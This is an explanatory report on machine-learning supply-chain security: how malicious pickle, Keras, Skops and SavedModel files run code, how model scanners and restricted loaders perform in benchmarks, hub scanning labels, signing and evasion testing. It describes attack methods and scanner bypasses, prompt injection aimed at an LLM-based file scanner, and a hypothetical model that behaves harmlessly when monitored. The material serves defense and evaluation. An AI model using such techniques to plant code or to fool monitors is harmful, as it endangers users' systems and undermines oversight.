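In the Catalog, a filter that stops 95 of every 100 prompt injections would earn the same coverage claim as one that stops 30. OWASP grades its ten tools as high, medium or low on popularity, community support, scalability and ease of integration, but not on how many weaknesses they find. A tool with more than 3,000 GitHub stars gets a "high" for popularity. OWASP also warns that tools for evasion testing often rely on published attacks, so a model that passes may still be vulnerable to new ones.

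Maps of security tools can overstate even what a tool is meant to do. *AI Security Landscape*, which OWASP says is not an endorsement, lists Apex Security AI against all ten risks in the LLM Top 10, including misinformation, and Promptfoo against one. The difference may only reflect how freely someone filled in each entry, and it can't be a measure of quality.

The directory describes NeuralTrust's model scanner as checking models for unsafe code and poisoned files, but lists it as covering nine of the ten agentic risks, including the exploitation of people's trust in agents. The listing omits supply chain vulnerabilities, the risk the scanner most obviously addresses. Trend Micro's entry has the same gap, so the fault may lie with the directory's labels rather than with either vendor.

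Measuring how well the products work requires attacking them and counting what gets through. *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0*, from the testing company SecureIQLab, describes how to do this for runtime products. It defines 32 scenarios that cover a model's input, its output and the documents it retrieves, and maps them to OWASP's LLM Top 10 and MITRE's ATLAS. Few buyers have results from their own systems to use instead. According to IANS's *CISO data reveals temporary AI risk confidence*, only 29 percent of organizations have tested their AI security.

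## How well do scanners catch malicious model files?

On benchmarks, free scanners catch most of the malicious model files they can read, but they fail to read some files and often flag harmless ones. In a scan of real uploads, the weakest scanner caught fewer than a third of the malicious files. Most published tests use pickle files, because almost every malicious model that researchers have found on Hugging Face is in that format. The tests cover only harmful code, since these scanners don't look for backdoors in a model's weights.

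### How loading a pickle file can run code

A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding a Python object, and loading the file runs them in order. PyTorch uses pickle by default to save and load models, according to its *Serialization semantics* documentation.

As *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes, Python reads one instruction at a time and keeps the unfinished parts of the object on a stack, a pile that each instruction can add to or take from. Most instructions only create simple values, such as a number or a list. When Python reaches the stop instruction, it returns the object on top of the stack to the program that asked for the model.

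Simple values aren't enough to rebuild a model, so a few instructions act on functions and other objects outside the file. *DITTO* (Qin, Li et al., 2026) groups these into import, invoke and alter instructions. An import instruction fetches a function or other object by name from the computer's Python libraries. An invoke instruction runs a function with arguments that the file supplies. An alter instruction changes an existing object, for example by adding an entry to a list.

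A harmless pickle file might import the PyTorch function that rebuilds an array of weights, call it with the array's size and number type, and attach the result to the model. A malicious file can use the same kinds of instructions to import a Python function that runs operating-system commands and call it with a command the attacker wrote. Python runs the command because the pickle format doesn't restrict which functions a file can import.

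Security researchers have publicized this danger since 2011, but developers still use pickle because it can save almost any Python object. Qin and colleagues checked 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month. They found 9,544 pickle files in 929 of them (9.3 percent), including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9 percent of repositories with similar download numbers. Their count included older repositories, so the gap suggests that new models mostly come in safer formats while old pickle files remain popular.

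### Scanners that match names

ModelScan, Fickling and PickleScan read a file's instructions without running them, then check the names of imported functions against lists. ModelScan uses a denylist and flags names that its developers consider dangerous. Fickling, from the security company Trail of Bits, uses an allowlist and flags everything that isn't on it. PickleScan, which Hugging Face runs on uploaded files, uses both kinds of list.

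A scanner that uses a denylist misses any dangerous function that isn't on the list. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) argues that nobody can write a complete denylist, because it would have to cover virtually every Python library. An allowlist avoids that problem but flags harmless functions that haven't yet been added to it.

Both kinds of list also work poorly for functions that have both good and bad uses. Python's "getattr" fetches a named part of an object. Many image-recognition models need it to load, but an attacker can use it to fetch something dangerous. A scanner that checks only the function's name has to flag both the harmless and the malicious files, or neither. Researchers have also built malicious files that get past these scanners, because a scanner may miss some of a file's instructions or misinterpret what they do.

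Fickling's package description, *Fickling*, lists two separate modes. The allowlist in the general safety check approves only a few basic Python names, so it flags nearly every real model. For the second mode, Trail of Bits built a longer allowlist for machine learning from 3,000 pickle files in popular Hugging Face repositories. In the company's own test, this list blocked all the malicious files and passed 99 percent of the harmless ones. Trail of Bits made the malicious files by inserting attacks into harmless ones, and it doesn't say whether the harmless test files were separate from the 3,000 it used to write the list. The result is promising, but it needs an outside test. Published error rates for the general check don't apply to the machine learning mode.

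### Loaders that refuse unapproved functions

Fickling's machine-learning mode works as a restricted loader, which opens a file but stops if the file tries to use a function that isn't on an approved list. PyTorch has its own restricted loader, called weights-only mode, which became the default in version 2.6. *BC-Breaking Change*, a post by the PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki, told users that files containing only ordinary arrays of weights should load as before, but that files containing a whole saved model would fail to load unless the user turned the protection off.

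Kellas and colleagues tested weights-only mode on 252 harmless and 84 malicious models. It blocked all the malicious ones but also refused 95 of the harmless ones. Those 95 were all the harmless models from four of the 16 libraries in the test: flair for text, PyAnnote for audio, and two versions of the YOLO image-recognition software. Many teams will therefore have no trouble with weights-only mode, but others will have to approve extra functions by hand or switch it off. Flair switches it off in its own code, so its users lose the protection without choosing to.

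PickleBall, which Kellas and colleagues built, creates a separate list of allowed functions for each library. It analyzes the library's source code to work out which functions a model of that type needs. It blocked all 84 malicious models but also refused 51 of the 252 harmless ones, including 44 YOLO models. Many YOLO files refer to the same function by different names, so the names in the files didn't match those on the list.

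PickleBall takes a median of 14 seconds to write a list of approved functions and then adds almost nothing to loading time. But the researchers had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand before the analysis worked. They also haven't ruled out that an attacker could do harm by combining approved functions, although they knew of no such attack.

A restricted loader that blocks a safe file causes more trouble than a scanner that flags one, because users can still load a flagged file after checking it. Restricted loaders suit teams that can choose a model that loads under the restrictions, but teams that need a particular model may have to rely on a scanner.

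### The DITTO study

Qin and colleagues tested the three scanners and their own, DITTO, on a collection of 959 harmless and 92 malicious files they call PickleBench.

| Scanner | Scanning coverage | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Malicious files not flagged, of 92 | Average time per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% | 16 | 0.16 seconds |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% | 7 | 0.21 seconds |
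| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% | 10 | 0.25 seconds |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% | 0 | 4.2 seconds |

Qin and colleagues don't report how many malicious files each scanner failed to flag, but their other figures imply it. The false-negative rate leaves out files that a scanner couldn't read, which is reasonable because a scanner that crashes hasn't called the file safe. PickleScan has a false-negative rate of zero, for example, but gave no verdict on seven malicious files. ModelScan passed seven and couldn't read another nine, so a user who loads every file that isn't flagged would have loaded 17 percent of the malicious files.

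In *Beyond F1* (2026), Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues at eBay tested scanners on artificial files, counting near-identical copies as one. ModelScan gave a verdict on only 67 of 135 items, and all 67 verdicts were right. It didn't finish the other 68, which included 48 of the 70 malicious items.

Teams can guard against this in their automated checks. According to Protect AI's documentation, ModelScan returns different exit codes for a failed scan and for finding no supported files. PickleScan also has a separate code for a failed scan, according to its package description, *Security scanner detecting Python Pickle files performing suspicious actions*. A script that blocks a file only when the scanner reports malware will let unread files through, so it should also block those until someone has looked at them.

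### How DITTO reaches a verdict

DITTO examines both a function's name and what the file does with the function. It first opens the file with the framework's own loading code, so that it finds the same instructions a user's program would. It then takes over before Python runs them.

DITTO simulates routine instructions, such as building a list. When an instruction would import, call or alter something that isn't on PyTorch's weights-only list, DITTO records the instruction and its arguments without running it. The record, called a trace, shows where each questionable function came from and what the file would have done with it.

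A trace has about 3,000 steps on average, most of them harmless. DITTO keeps only the steps connected to a questionable function, which leaves about 400, and sends these to a language model. The language model describes how the file uses each function, then labels the file "likely benign" or "likely malicious" and explains the label. When the researchers sent whole traces instead, false alarms rose from seven to 50.

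ModelScan, PickleScan and Fickling all flagged one of the harmless files, a YOLO11 model that uses "getattr". The trace showed that the file used this function to fetch a standard part of the model's detection layer and did not access the network or other files, and the language model correctly labeled it benign. In a malicious file that DITTO caught, only two of 258 steps mattered. In those steps, the file imported a function that runs text as code and then gave it text to run.

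The language model accounts for 96 percent of DITTO's running time. At the measured speeds, 10,000 files would take DITTO almost 12 hours and PickleScan about 34 minutes. If the language model runs on another company's servers, that company also receives part of the trace, which may matter to a team that scans confidential models.

The results depend heavily on which language model DITTO uses. The figures in the table are averages of three runs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, DITTO made no errors and took 1.1 seconds per file. With GPT-4.1-nano, it raised only three false alarms but missed 24 of the 92 malicious files. Qin and colleagues say these 24 were demonstrations, such as files that run a command to print a message. The files still ran commands, which an attacker could replace with harmful ones, though someone who wants to block only files that do real damage might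 accept those misses.

Using a language model to scan files also introduces its own kinds of error. DITTO raised 20 false alarms across the three runs with DeepSeek. In seven of them, the model explained why the file looked harmless and then labeled it malicious. An attacker could also put a prompt injection in the file to influence the verdict. DITTO still caught the attack when the researchers tried a simple injection, but they acknowledge that a more sophisticated one might work.

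### How far to trust the benchmark

Qin and colleagues built both DITTO and the benchmark. They took 336 of the benchmark's files from the collection Kellas and colleagues made for PickleBall, after correcting one label. The other 715 came from their own study of where existing scanners fail, which also guided DITTO's design.

The researchers made nine of the 92 malicious files themselves to show weaknesses in existing scanners. Seven of the nine used methods that other researchers had already published. ModelScan, PickleScan and Fickling did badly on these nine files. Without them, PickleScan would have flagged every malicious file and Fickling all but one. Including such attacks is fair because a real attacker can read the same research, but the researchers chose how many to include, and that number affects the scores.

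The harmless files aren't a random sample either. They include 685 for which Hugging Face had no valid scan result and 21 that it had wrongly marked as unsafe.

A detector often does worse on files that someone else collected. In *SafePickle*, Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin (2026) trained a classifier to recognize malicious files from how often each type of instruction appears. In tests, it wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the harmless files in their own collection but 39 percent of those in the PickleBall collection. DITTO may do better on other collections because it doesn't learn from labeled files, but 92 malicious files are too few to establish that it misses nothing. Even if they were a random sample of all malicious files, a scanner that misses 3 percent would have about a 6 percent chance of catching all 92.

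### False alarms on a hub

Take again 10,000 files, ten of them malicious, as in the earlier example of false alarms on a hub. If each scanner reads every file and has the same error rates as on PickleBench, the results would be:

| Scanner | Malicious files flagged | False alarms | Chance that a flagged file is malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | about 9 | about 490 | 1 in 54 |
| PickleScan | 10 | about 2,867 | 1 in 288 |
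| Fickling | about 10 | about 9,940 | 1 in 1,000 |
| DITTO | 10 | about 70 | 1 in 8 |

PickleScan wrongly flags 28.7 percent of the 9,990 harmless files, and DITTO wrongly flags 0.7 percent. If each flagged file took an engineer ten minutes to check, PickleScan's false alarms would take about 480 hours and DITTO's about 13. The engineer's time saved is worth far more than the extra 11 hours of computer time. In practice, nobody would spend 480 hours on this, and people who see hundreds of false warnings for each real one tend to ignore them all.

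A rate of ten malicious files in 10,000 is roughly realistic. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) reports a scan of 105,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face between March 25 and May 5, 2026. The scan used the paper's own tool, ModelShield, which runs each model and records what it does to the computer. It found 41 malicious models, about four in every 10,000. The paper describes only two of them as real-world malware.

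Ali and Case also ran ModelScan, PickleScan, Fickling and ModelAudit, Promptfoo's free scanner, on 10,000 of the uploads. Together, the four flagged 565 models. Ali and Case inspected these by hand and found eight that were malicious, or about 70 false alarms for each real one. That is fewer false alarms than the PickleBench rates for PickleScan or Fickling would predict. One likely reason is that many ordinary uploads contain nothing a scanner would flag, whereas a large share of the files in PickleBench are hard for scanners to classify.

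The scanners also missed more on the hub than on the benchmarks. Of the 41 malicious models, ModelScan caught 12, PickleScan 23, Fickling 33 and ModelAudit 38. These figures may be too high or too low, because the 41 are only the models that ModelShield found. In the smaller set of 10,000, ModelShield missed three of the eight malicious models.

### Why the studies disagree

Several teams have tested the same scanners on the PickleBall files, or nearly the same set, and reported very different error rates. ModelScan's false-positive rate was 6.3 percent in tests by Kellas et al. and by Ali and Case, but 100 percent in tests by Ohayon et al. Ohayon et al. counted a detection whenever ModelScan reported any issue, but a gap this wide probably also reflects how they ran the tool.

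Fickling's results differ even more. Ali and Case report that it missed 82 of the 84 malicious files, largely because it couldn't read them. Qin and colleagues report a false-negative rate of 1.2 percent on a set of mostly the same files, but they exclude files that Fickling couldn't read. Fickling evidently read more of the files in their test, and the two teams may also have used different versions of it.

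The false-alarm counts for PickleScan seem to differ because the two studies counted different warnings. Ali and Case found that it wrongly flagged 16 of the 252 harmless files, while Qin and colleagues' counts imply about 95 false alarms on almost the same files. PickleScan separates names it knows to be dangerous from names it doesn't recognize, and Qin and colleagues probably counted both. On Hugging Face, they found that 2,998 of 8,859 scanned pickle files had a "caution" label but only 21 had an "unsafe" one. A team that investigates only the stronger warning will have much less work but will miss attacks that use unfamiliar functions.

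Researchers also disagree about what makes a file malicious. ModelShield flagged none of the 252 harmless models but missed 37 of the 84 malicious ones. Of those 37, 23 ran without doing anything that Ali and Case consider harmful, and 16 of these only printed text. Others needed Windows or software that the test computer didn't have, which is a real weakness of any tool that must run a file to judge it. A scanner that reads a file's instructions without running them can catch an attack that wouldn't work on the scanner's own computer.

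ModelAudit had the opposite problem in tests by Lan and colleagues. It caught all 70 malicious items but also flagged 60 of the 65 harmless ones. Many of the harmless items contained custom code that could have done damage but didn't. Those 60 warnings would be correct for a company that bans all model files able to run code, but they would make the tool almost useless to a team that needs custom models.

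Error rates from different studies can't be ranked together, because a comparison is fair only when the same people ran the scanners on the same files and counted the results the same way. Still, ordinary antivirus software looks weak in every test that includes it. ClamAV, a free antivirus program, caught 4 percent of the malicious files that Ohayon and colleagues collected and 27 percent of those from PickleBall.

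### Paid scanners

None of these studies measured error rates for a paid model scanner. The main paid products, Protect AI's Guardian, JFrog's scanner and Cisco's AI Defense, may well be better than the free tools, but their error rates don't seem to be public.

In the closest thing to an independent test, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025, *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*) uploaded their own test files to Hugging Face, which shows scan results from Guardian and JFrog. Both scanners caught an ordinary malicious pickle file. Guardian also warned about harmless custom code in Keras files. The test used only a handful of files made to explore particular weaknesses, so it can't provide an error rate.

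Cisco has disclosed that some malformed pickle files crashed its commercial scanner until its engineers fixed the fault. Paid tools can therefore fail to read files for the same reasons as free ones.

Ohayon and colleagues found that VirusTotal, a service that combines dozens of antivirus engines, flagged under 8 percent of malicious files. They only looked up each file's digital fingerprint to see whether any engine had flagged that exact file before, so the figure doesn't show how many malicious files a new scan would catch.

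Vendors could report how accurate their scanners are without revealing how they work. Lan and colleagues have published their test files, the correct labels and the raw output of each scanner they tested, so a buyer can ask a vendor to run its scanner on the same files and report how many it read, how many malicious ones it missed and how many harmless ones it flagged.

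## How does protection differ between frameworks, file formats and model hubs?

The safest model files contain only numbers, so the user has to get the rest of the model from somewhere else. Files that restore a whole model are more convenient but harder to secure. Frameworks have added protections for these files, but researchers have repeatedly found ways around them. Hubs mostly leave securing them to the frameworks and their users.

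### What each framework saves

*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* compares the five frameworks that were most popular in a 2022 survey of data scientists. Keras, TensorFlow and PyTorch are mainly for neural networks, the kind of model behind image recognition and chatbots. XGBoost and scikit-learn are mainly for models that make predictions from tables of data. Each framework offers several ways to save a model, and the choice between them often affects security more than the choice of framework does.

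| Framework | What it saves | Does the file alone restore the model? | Protection on loading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keras | .keras archive | Usually | Safe mode, on by default |
| Keras | Older .h5 file | Usually | None before version 3.11.3, safe mode since |
| Keras | Weights only | No | The file has no place for code |
| TensorFlow | SavedModel | Yes | None |
| TensorFlow | Training checkpoint | No | The file has no place for code |
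| PyTorch | Whole model, as pickle | Usually | None |
| PyTorch | Weights, as pickle | No | Weights-only mode, on by default |
| scikit-learn | Pickle and similar formats | Yes | None |
| scikit-learn | Skops | Yes | The user must approve unfamiliar types |
| scikit-learn | ONNX | Yes, for making predictions | Limited set of operations |
| XGBoost | JSON | Yes, but without some training settings | The file has no place for code |
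| XGBoost | Pickle | Yes | None |

Keeping code out of model files is easiest for XGBoost because its models all have the same basic structure. The library already contains the code, so the file only has to supply numbers and settings. However, XGBoost's documentation recommends pickle to people who need the training settings that the file leaves out, for example when several computers share the training.

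Users of PyTorch's weights-only mode still need the Python code that defines the model's structure. If that code comes from the same untrusted source as the weights, an attacker can put malicious code in it. Keras's weights-only files and TensorFlow's checkpoints have the same drawback.

TensorFlow's SavedModel format can carry an attack even though it contains no Python code. It stores a model as a graph, which is a set of operations and the connections between them, and some of TensorFlow's operations can read files or send data over a network. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues ran four attacks that other researchers had built from these operations (*Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, 2026). One sends a private file to the attacker, and another gives the attacker remote access to the computer. The attacks start when the model makes a prediction, so a tool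 that only watches the model load would miss them. TensorFlow's developers warn that untrusted SavedModels are unsafe.

### What safer formats give up

ONNX also stores a graph, but it permits only a limited set of operations meant for machine learning. scikit-learn's documentation calls ONNX the "most secure solution" for saving models. However, the conversion tool doesn't support many scikit-learn models, and the converted model loses its original Python object, so the documentation recommends ONNX only for making predictions. Developers can add operations from outside libraries, but then they have to trust those libraries too.

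Hugging Face created Safetensors as an alternative to pickle. The format stores a model's weights but not its structure. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) explains that a file consists of a JSON header of at most 100 megabytes, which describes the arrays of weights, followed by the weights themselves. The format has no place to store a function for the loader to run. Safetensors is now the default format on Hugging Face.

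The code needed to run a popular model from a Safetensors file usually comes from a well-known library. Unusual models are harder to make safe by switching to Safetensors. *PAIT-KERAS-301*, Palo Alto Networks' warning page about custom code in Keras models, recommends the switch. Switching removes the code from the file, but a model with a custom layer won't work until the user gets the layer's code from another source.

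GGUF is a format for running language models, often on personal computers. Programs such as llama.cpp contain the code for each model structure they support, so a GGUF file mainly supplies weights and settings. The format is less suitable for further training or for changing a model's structure, but most of its users only want to run a model. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* tests neither GGUF nor Safetensors, and suggests both for future research.

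None of these three formats protects against a backdoor in the weights.

### How a JSON file can run code

Keras and Skops both use JSON, a plain-text format for names, numbers and lists, to describe the Python objects that make up a model. A .keras file might give the name of a layer, the Python module that contains it, and the layer's settings. Keras then imports whatever has that name and calls it with those settings. Loading a JSON-based model can therefore run code, although developers often assume these formats are safe because JSON itself contains no instructions for a computer to run.

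Pickle's import and invoke instructions do much the same thing. If the loader doesn't check names strictly, an attacker can replace the name of a layer with the name of a function that runs commands. Google's security team summed this up to the researchers as "models are code". Safety therefore depends on the loader's checks and on how many kinds of object a file may describe. XGBoost also uses JSON but has only one family of models to rebuild, which gives an attacker far fewer options.

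### Six flaws in Keras and Skops

Keras's safe mode is supposed to stop untrusted code in Lambda layers, which let developers put their own Python functions into a model. Skops, which Hugging Face introduced for scikit-learn in 2022, lists any untrusted types in a file and won't load it until the user approves them. Researchers read the source code of both and found three flaws in each, all of which let a malicious file run an attacker's code.

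| Software | Flaw | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Keras | A file could name an ordinary Python function as a layer | Version 3.9 allows imports only from trusted modules |
| Keras | A file could use Keras's own internal functions to turn safe mode off | Stricter checks on imported objects, and a ban on several internal functions |
| Keras | Safe mode had no effect on older .h5 files, and Keras gave no warning | Version 3.11.3 applies safe mode to them |
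| Skops | The list for the user to approve left out some of what the file would access | Version 0.12.0 lists it |
| Skops | The loader checked one name but ran a function with another | Version 0.12.0 makes the two match |
| Skops | A tool for documenting models switched to unsafe loading if the file wasn't a real Skops archive | Version 0.13.0 asks for permission first |

The second Keras flaw bypassed the fix for the first. After Keras limited imports mainly to its own modules, the researchers found something dangerous inside those modules. In the first two Skops flaws, the list shown to users didn't match what the file would do, so even a careful reviewer could have approved a malicious file.

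Before this study, the public CVE list of software vulnerabilities had no entry for the .keras format or for safe mode, probably because few people had looked for flaws in them. Someone reported a related weakness to a bug bounty site in February 2024, but the site appears to have rejected the report. Keras fixed the problem in January 2025 without announcing it.

When the researchers reported the .h5 flaw, Google's open-source security team declined to fix it. The team said it "won't treat Keras safe_mode as a security boundary", meaning a protection users can depend on to keep an attacker out. It added that Keras's own developers might disagree, and they did fix the flaw. OSV's *GHSA-36rr-ww3j-vrjv* (2025), an entry in a public database of open-source software flaws, lists its severity as high. Safe mode is still worth leaving on, but Google's position is a good reason not to load a stranger's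 file just because safe mode is on.

Fixes also reach users slowly. Keras 3.9.0 was the most downloaded version in the three weeks after its release in March 2025, but two versions from 2023 came next, with 1.1 million and 900,000 downloads.

### Later flaws in Keras and PyTorch

Keras has a layer that loads a TensorFlow SavedModel, with all the risks of that format. Digregorio and colleagues noticed that the layer bypassed safe mode and told the Keras team, which already knew. OSV's *CVE-2026-1462* (2026) confirms that an attacker could use the layer to run code even with safe mode on. Keras 3.13.2, released in January 2026, made safe mode block the layer, according to its release notes.

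A Keras flaw published in February 2026 affected files that contain only weights. VersionEye's *Python/keras/3.13.1*, a page on known flaws in that version, explains that a malicious file could make Keras read another file on the user's computer and copy its contents into the model's weights. Anyone who later received the model, or could query it, might recover those contents. Safe mode didn't prevent this because it checks how Keras rebuilds objects, not how it reads weights. Keras now blocks the external links that made this possible, and version 3.12.2 extends the block to older .h5 files, according to its release notes.

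Two more flaws, disclosed in July and August 2026, affect developers who call certain Keras functions directly without setting safe mode. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3631* (2026) traces one to code that treated "not set" as "off". In the other, a layer that wraps a PyTorch model loads pickle data without restrictions. The database lists versions 3.12.3 and 3.15.0 as fixed for both flaws, but the description in OSV's *GHSA-v2w2-w228-c444* (2026) lists 3.15.0 as vulnerable. Developers can avoid this uncertainty by explicitly turning on safe mode around these calls.

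PyTorch's restricted loader has had a serious flaw too. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) describes how a malicious file loaded in weights-only mode could corrupt the computer's memory and possibly run code. Version 2.10.0 fixed the flaw, but PyTorch's *torch.load* documentation still tells users never to load data from an untrusted source. PyTorch may eventually rely less on pickle. Safetensors moved to the PyTorch Foundation in April 2026, and its developers are working with the PyTorch team on using it inside PyTorch.

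Counts of known flaws don't show which framework is safer. Digregorio and colleagues searched the CVE list for flaws that would let someone use a malicious model to attack a user's computer, and found seven in Keras and one in PyTorch. But if a PyTorch user turns weights-only mode off, any pickle file can run code, and that doesn't count as a flaw because pickle is designed to work that way.

### Protection on five hubs

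| Hub | Where the models are | Documented protection |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | On the hub | Scans for malware, suspicious pickle files and leaked passwords, plus outside scanners |
| Kaggle Models | On the hub | No scanning; Kaggle's online notebooks run in isolation |
| TensorFlow Hub | On Kaggle since 2023 | None |
| Keras Hub | On the hub | None beyond the .keras format |
| PyTorch Hub | In GitHub repositories | None |

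The other four hubs may run checks that they don't describe, but users can't rely on a check they don't know about. Kaggle's isolation protects people who run a model in its notebooks, but not people who download the file.

PyTorch Hub carries the most obvious risk. A single command downloads a GitHub repository and runs the Python code in it, so an attacker doesn't need to hide malicious code in a model file. The PyTorch team keeps a list of submitted models on its website, but the same command works with any public repository.

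### Hugging Face's labels

Hugging Face shows the result from each of its scanners and uses the most severe one as the file's overall label. With the company's permission, the researchers uploaded 11 files, seven of them malicious, several weeks after the flaws in Keras and Skops became public.

| Test file | Malicious? | Protect AI | JFrog | Overall label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Keras flaw | Yes | Unsafe | No issue | Unsafe |
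| Second Keras flaw | Yes | Suspicious | Stuck in the queue | None |
| Third Keras flaw (.h5 file) | Yes | No result | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| First two Skops flaws (two files) | Yes | No issue | Not a model | **Safe** |
| Third Skops flaw (pickle file) | Yes | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Malicious Lambda layer (.keras file) | Yes | No issue | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Harmless Lambda layer (two files) | No | Suspicious | Unsafe | **Unsafe** |
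| No Lambda layer (two files) | No | No issue | No issue | Safe |

ClamAV reported no issue with any of the files. PickleScan classed all 11 as "not a pickle", though one was a pickle. That file had the extension .skops. PickleScan flagged it when the researchers uploaded it again with extensions such as .pkl or .pt.

None of the scanners supported the Skops format, so the two malicious Skops files were labeled "Safe" when "Not scanned" would have been accurate. Hugging Face had promoted Skops as a secure way to share models, so its users had particular reason to believe the label.

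JFrog's report falsely warned of malicious code in the two harmless Lambda files, whose Lambda layers did nothing. JFrog built its scanner to reduce false positives, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on the company. Protect AI's scanner reacted to the Lambda layer in the harmless files but missed the malicious layer in a .keras file.

Using the most severe result lets one scanner make up for another's miss. Protect AI's scanner did this with the first Keras flaw, because Protect AI had written a rule for the attack after the flaw became public. But the method also passes on every scanner's false alarms. By April 2025, Protect AI had scanned 1.41 million repositories on Hugging Face and reported unsafe or suspicious content in 51,700 models, or about 3.7 percent. Ali and Case's scan of recent uploads found about four malicious models per 10,000, so most of these warnings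 probably concern files that could do harm but don't.

The scanners have changed since this test. VirusTotal (2025) announced in October 2025 that its results would also appear on Hugging Face's file pages. Adding scanners helps only if at least one can analyze the file's format. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on Protect AI says Protect AI's scanner catches "pickle, Keras, and other exploits", so users have to check the company's own list of threats to see whether the scanner now covers Skops.

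A missing label doesn't mean that a file is clean. Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* page says that an unlabelled file may be waiting for a scan, or its scan may have failed.

### Watching what a model does

A tool that runs a model and watches what it does doesn't need a rule for each way of hiding code in a file. Digregorio and colleagues built one that uses a list, for each framework, of what the framework normally does while loading a model or making a prediction. Reading the model's own file is normal, for example, but contacting a remote server is suspicious. The researchers wrote the lists after watching about 1,600 harmless models, and they estimate that an experienced analyst could add a new framework in one or two working days.

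The tool detected all 31 attacks that the researchers built or borrowed, including some that exploited a flaw in the SavedModel layer before it became public. The researchers then ran the tool on 77,974 PyTorch and Keras files from Hugging Face. It flagged 23, and a manual check found that all were malicious. Nobody checked the rest, so the number it missed is unknown.

The tool also has gaps in coverage. The researchers had to leave out another 10,815 files, 12 percent of those they collected, because the models needed extra software. They monitored the Hugging Face files only during loading, so they would have missed an attack triggered by the first prediction. The tool also has no defense against a model written to behave harmlessly when it detects monitoring, though the researchers knew of no such model.

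### How far users trust "safe"

*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* also includes a survey of 53 people who had shared or loaded models. The researchers showed them short programs that load someone else's model and asked how comfortable they would feel running each one, without mentioning that the study was about security.

| Program | Average comfort (out of 10) | People worried that the model could run harmful code |
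|---|---|---|
| Keras, safe mode off | 4.5 | 44 |
| Keras, safe mode on | 7.8 | 8 |
| PyTorch, weights-only mode off | 5.9 | 28 |
| PyTorch, weights-only mode on | 7.0 | 13 |

Some of the increase is reasonable, because both settings reduce the risk. But of the 44 people whose main field wasn't cybersecurity, only four still worried about harmful code with safe mode on. With the protection off, both frameworks can run code from the file, yet far fewer people worried about PyTorch. The names of the settings may also have influenced the answers, because PyTorch's "weights only: off" sounds like a technical detail rather than a warning like "safe mode: off".

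Of the 53 participants, 39 said hubs with built-in scanners, such as Hugging Face, would make them more comfortable. The sample is small, and the researchers recruited participants through social media and personal contacts, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general. The change for safe mode was large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance.

These users weren't careless. In 2024, CERT/CC, a US center that coordinates responses to software flaws, advised Keras users to upgrade to version 2.13 or later and make sure safe mode was on. In the same notice, it said that people expect a model only to compute predictions, and urged developers to make their software match that expectation.

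### What a signature proves

Signing lets users check who published a model and whether anyone has changed it since. The publisher's software computes a fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if any part of the file does. It then combines the fingerprint with a secret key to produce a signature. The user's software checks the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if someone has altered the file or signed it with a different key.

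This helps against an attacker who replaces a file on a hub or uploads a fake under a name similar to a famous company's. Earlier studies found that hubs did too little to verify where models came from. But Hugging Face lets people sign their commits, which are the recorded changes to a repository. The signature is stored in the repository's history, so someone who receives only a copy of the file has to go back to the repository to check the signature.

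A valid signature doesn't show that a model is harmless. Attackers can sign their own malware, and an honest company can sign a model without knowing that poisoned training data gave it a backdoor. The user also has to know which public key belongs to the publisher. If the file contains only weights, the code that goes with it needs a signature too.

After scanning and testing a model, a team can also sign its own copy and set its systems to load only files with that signature. An attacker who later gets into the file server can't swap in another model without the team's key.

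## What exists for predictive models?

Several free libraries attack predictive models to find their weaknesses. Researchers built most of them for image classifiers, and two of the four best known have had no release since mid-2024. People mainly use them to test for evasion, though some also include poisoning, extraction and privacy attacks. There are even fewer commercial products for testing predictive models this way.

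### How evasion testing works

An evasion test searches for an input that an attacker could realistically produce and that makes the model give a harmful wrong answer. OWASP's recommended procedure starts by limiting how far the tester may change an input. Without this limit the test would be meaningless, since replacing a photo of a stop sign with one of a tree also changes the answer.

For images, the limit is usually a number. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, set out the mathematics. In its simplest form, the attacker has an input x with the correct label y and looks for a change δ such that:

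f(x + δ) ≠ y and ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

Here f(x + δ) is the label the model gives to the altered input, ‖δ‖ₚ is the size of the change and ε is the limit on that size. The altered values must stay within a valid range, such as 0 to 1 for a pixel's brightness. Size means the largest change to any one pixel when p = ∞, the straight-line distance between the original and altered images when p = 2, and the number of pixels changed when p = 0.

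A toy model takes three pixel values, a, b and c, as input. It computes the score 4a − 2b + 3c − 1.2 and outputs "stop sign" if the score is above zero. An image with a = 0.5, b = 0.6 and c = 0.2 scores 0.2, so the model outputs "stop sign". The tester may change each pixel by up to 0.05.

**With full access to the model,** the tester can read the weights and knows which way to move each pixel. Lowering a and c by 0.05 and raising b by 0.05 reduces the score to −0.25, which changes the answer. Changes of just over 0.022 per pixel would have been enough. In a real neural network, the tester gets the same information from the gradient, which shows how a tiny change to each pixel would affect the score. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack, takes many small steps along the gradient and brings the image back within the limit whenever a step takes it outside.

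**A tester with access to outputs only** can raise *a* by 0.01, see the score rise from 0.20 to 0.24 and infer that its weight is 4. Two more queries reveal the other weights. A photo with 150,000 values would need 150,000 queries for a single step, so Square Attack tries random changes and keeps those that help. For models that return a label without a score, HopSkipJump starts from an image the model already gets wrong and moves it toward the original while the answer stays wrong.

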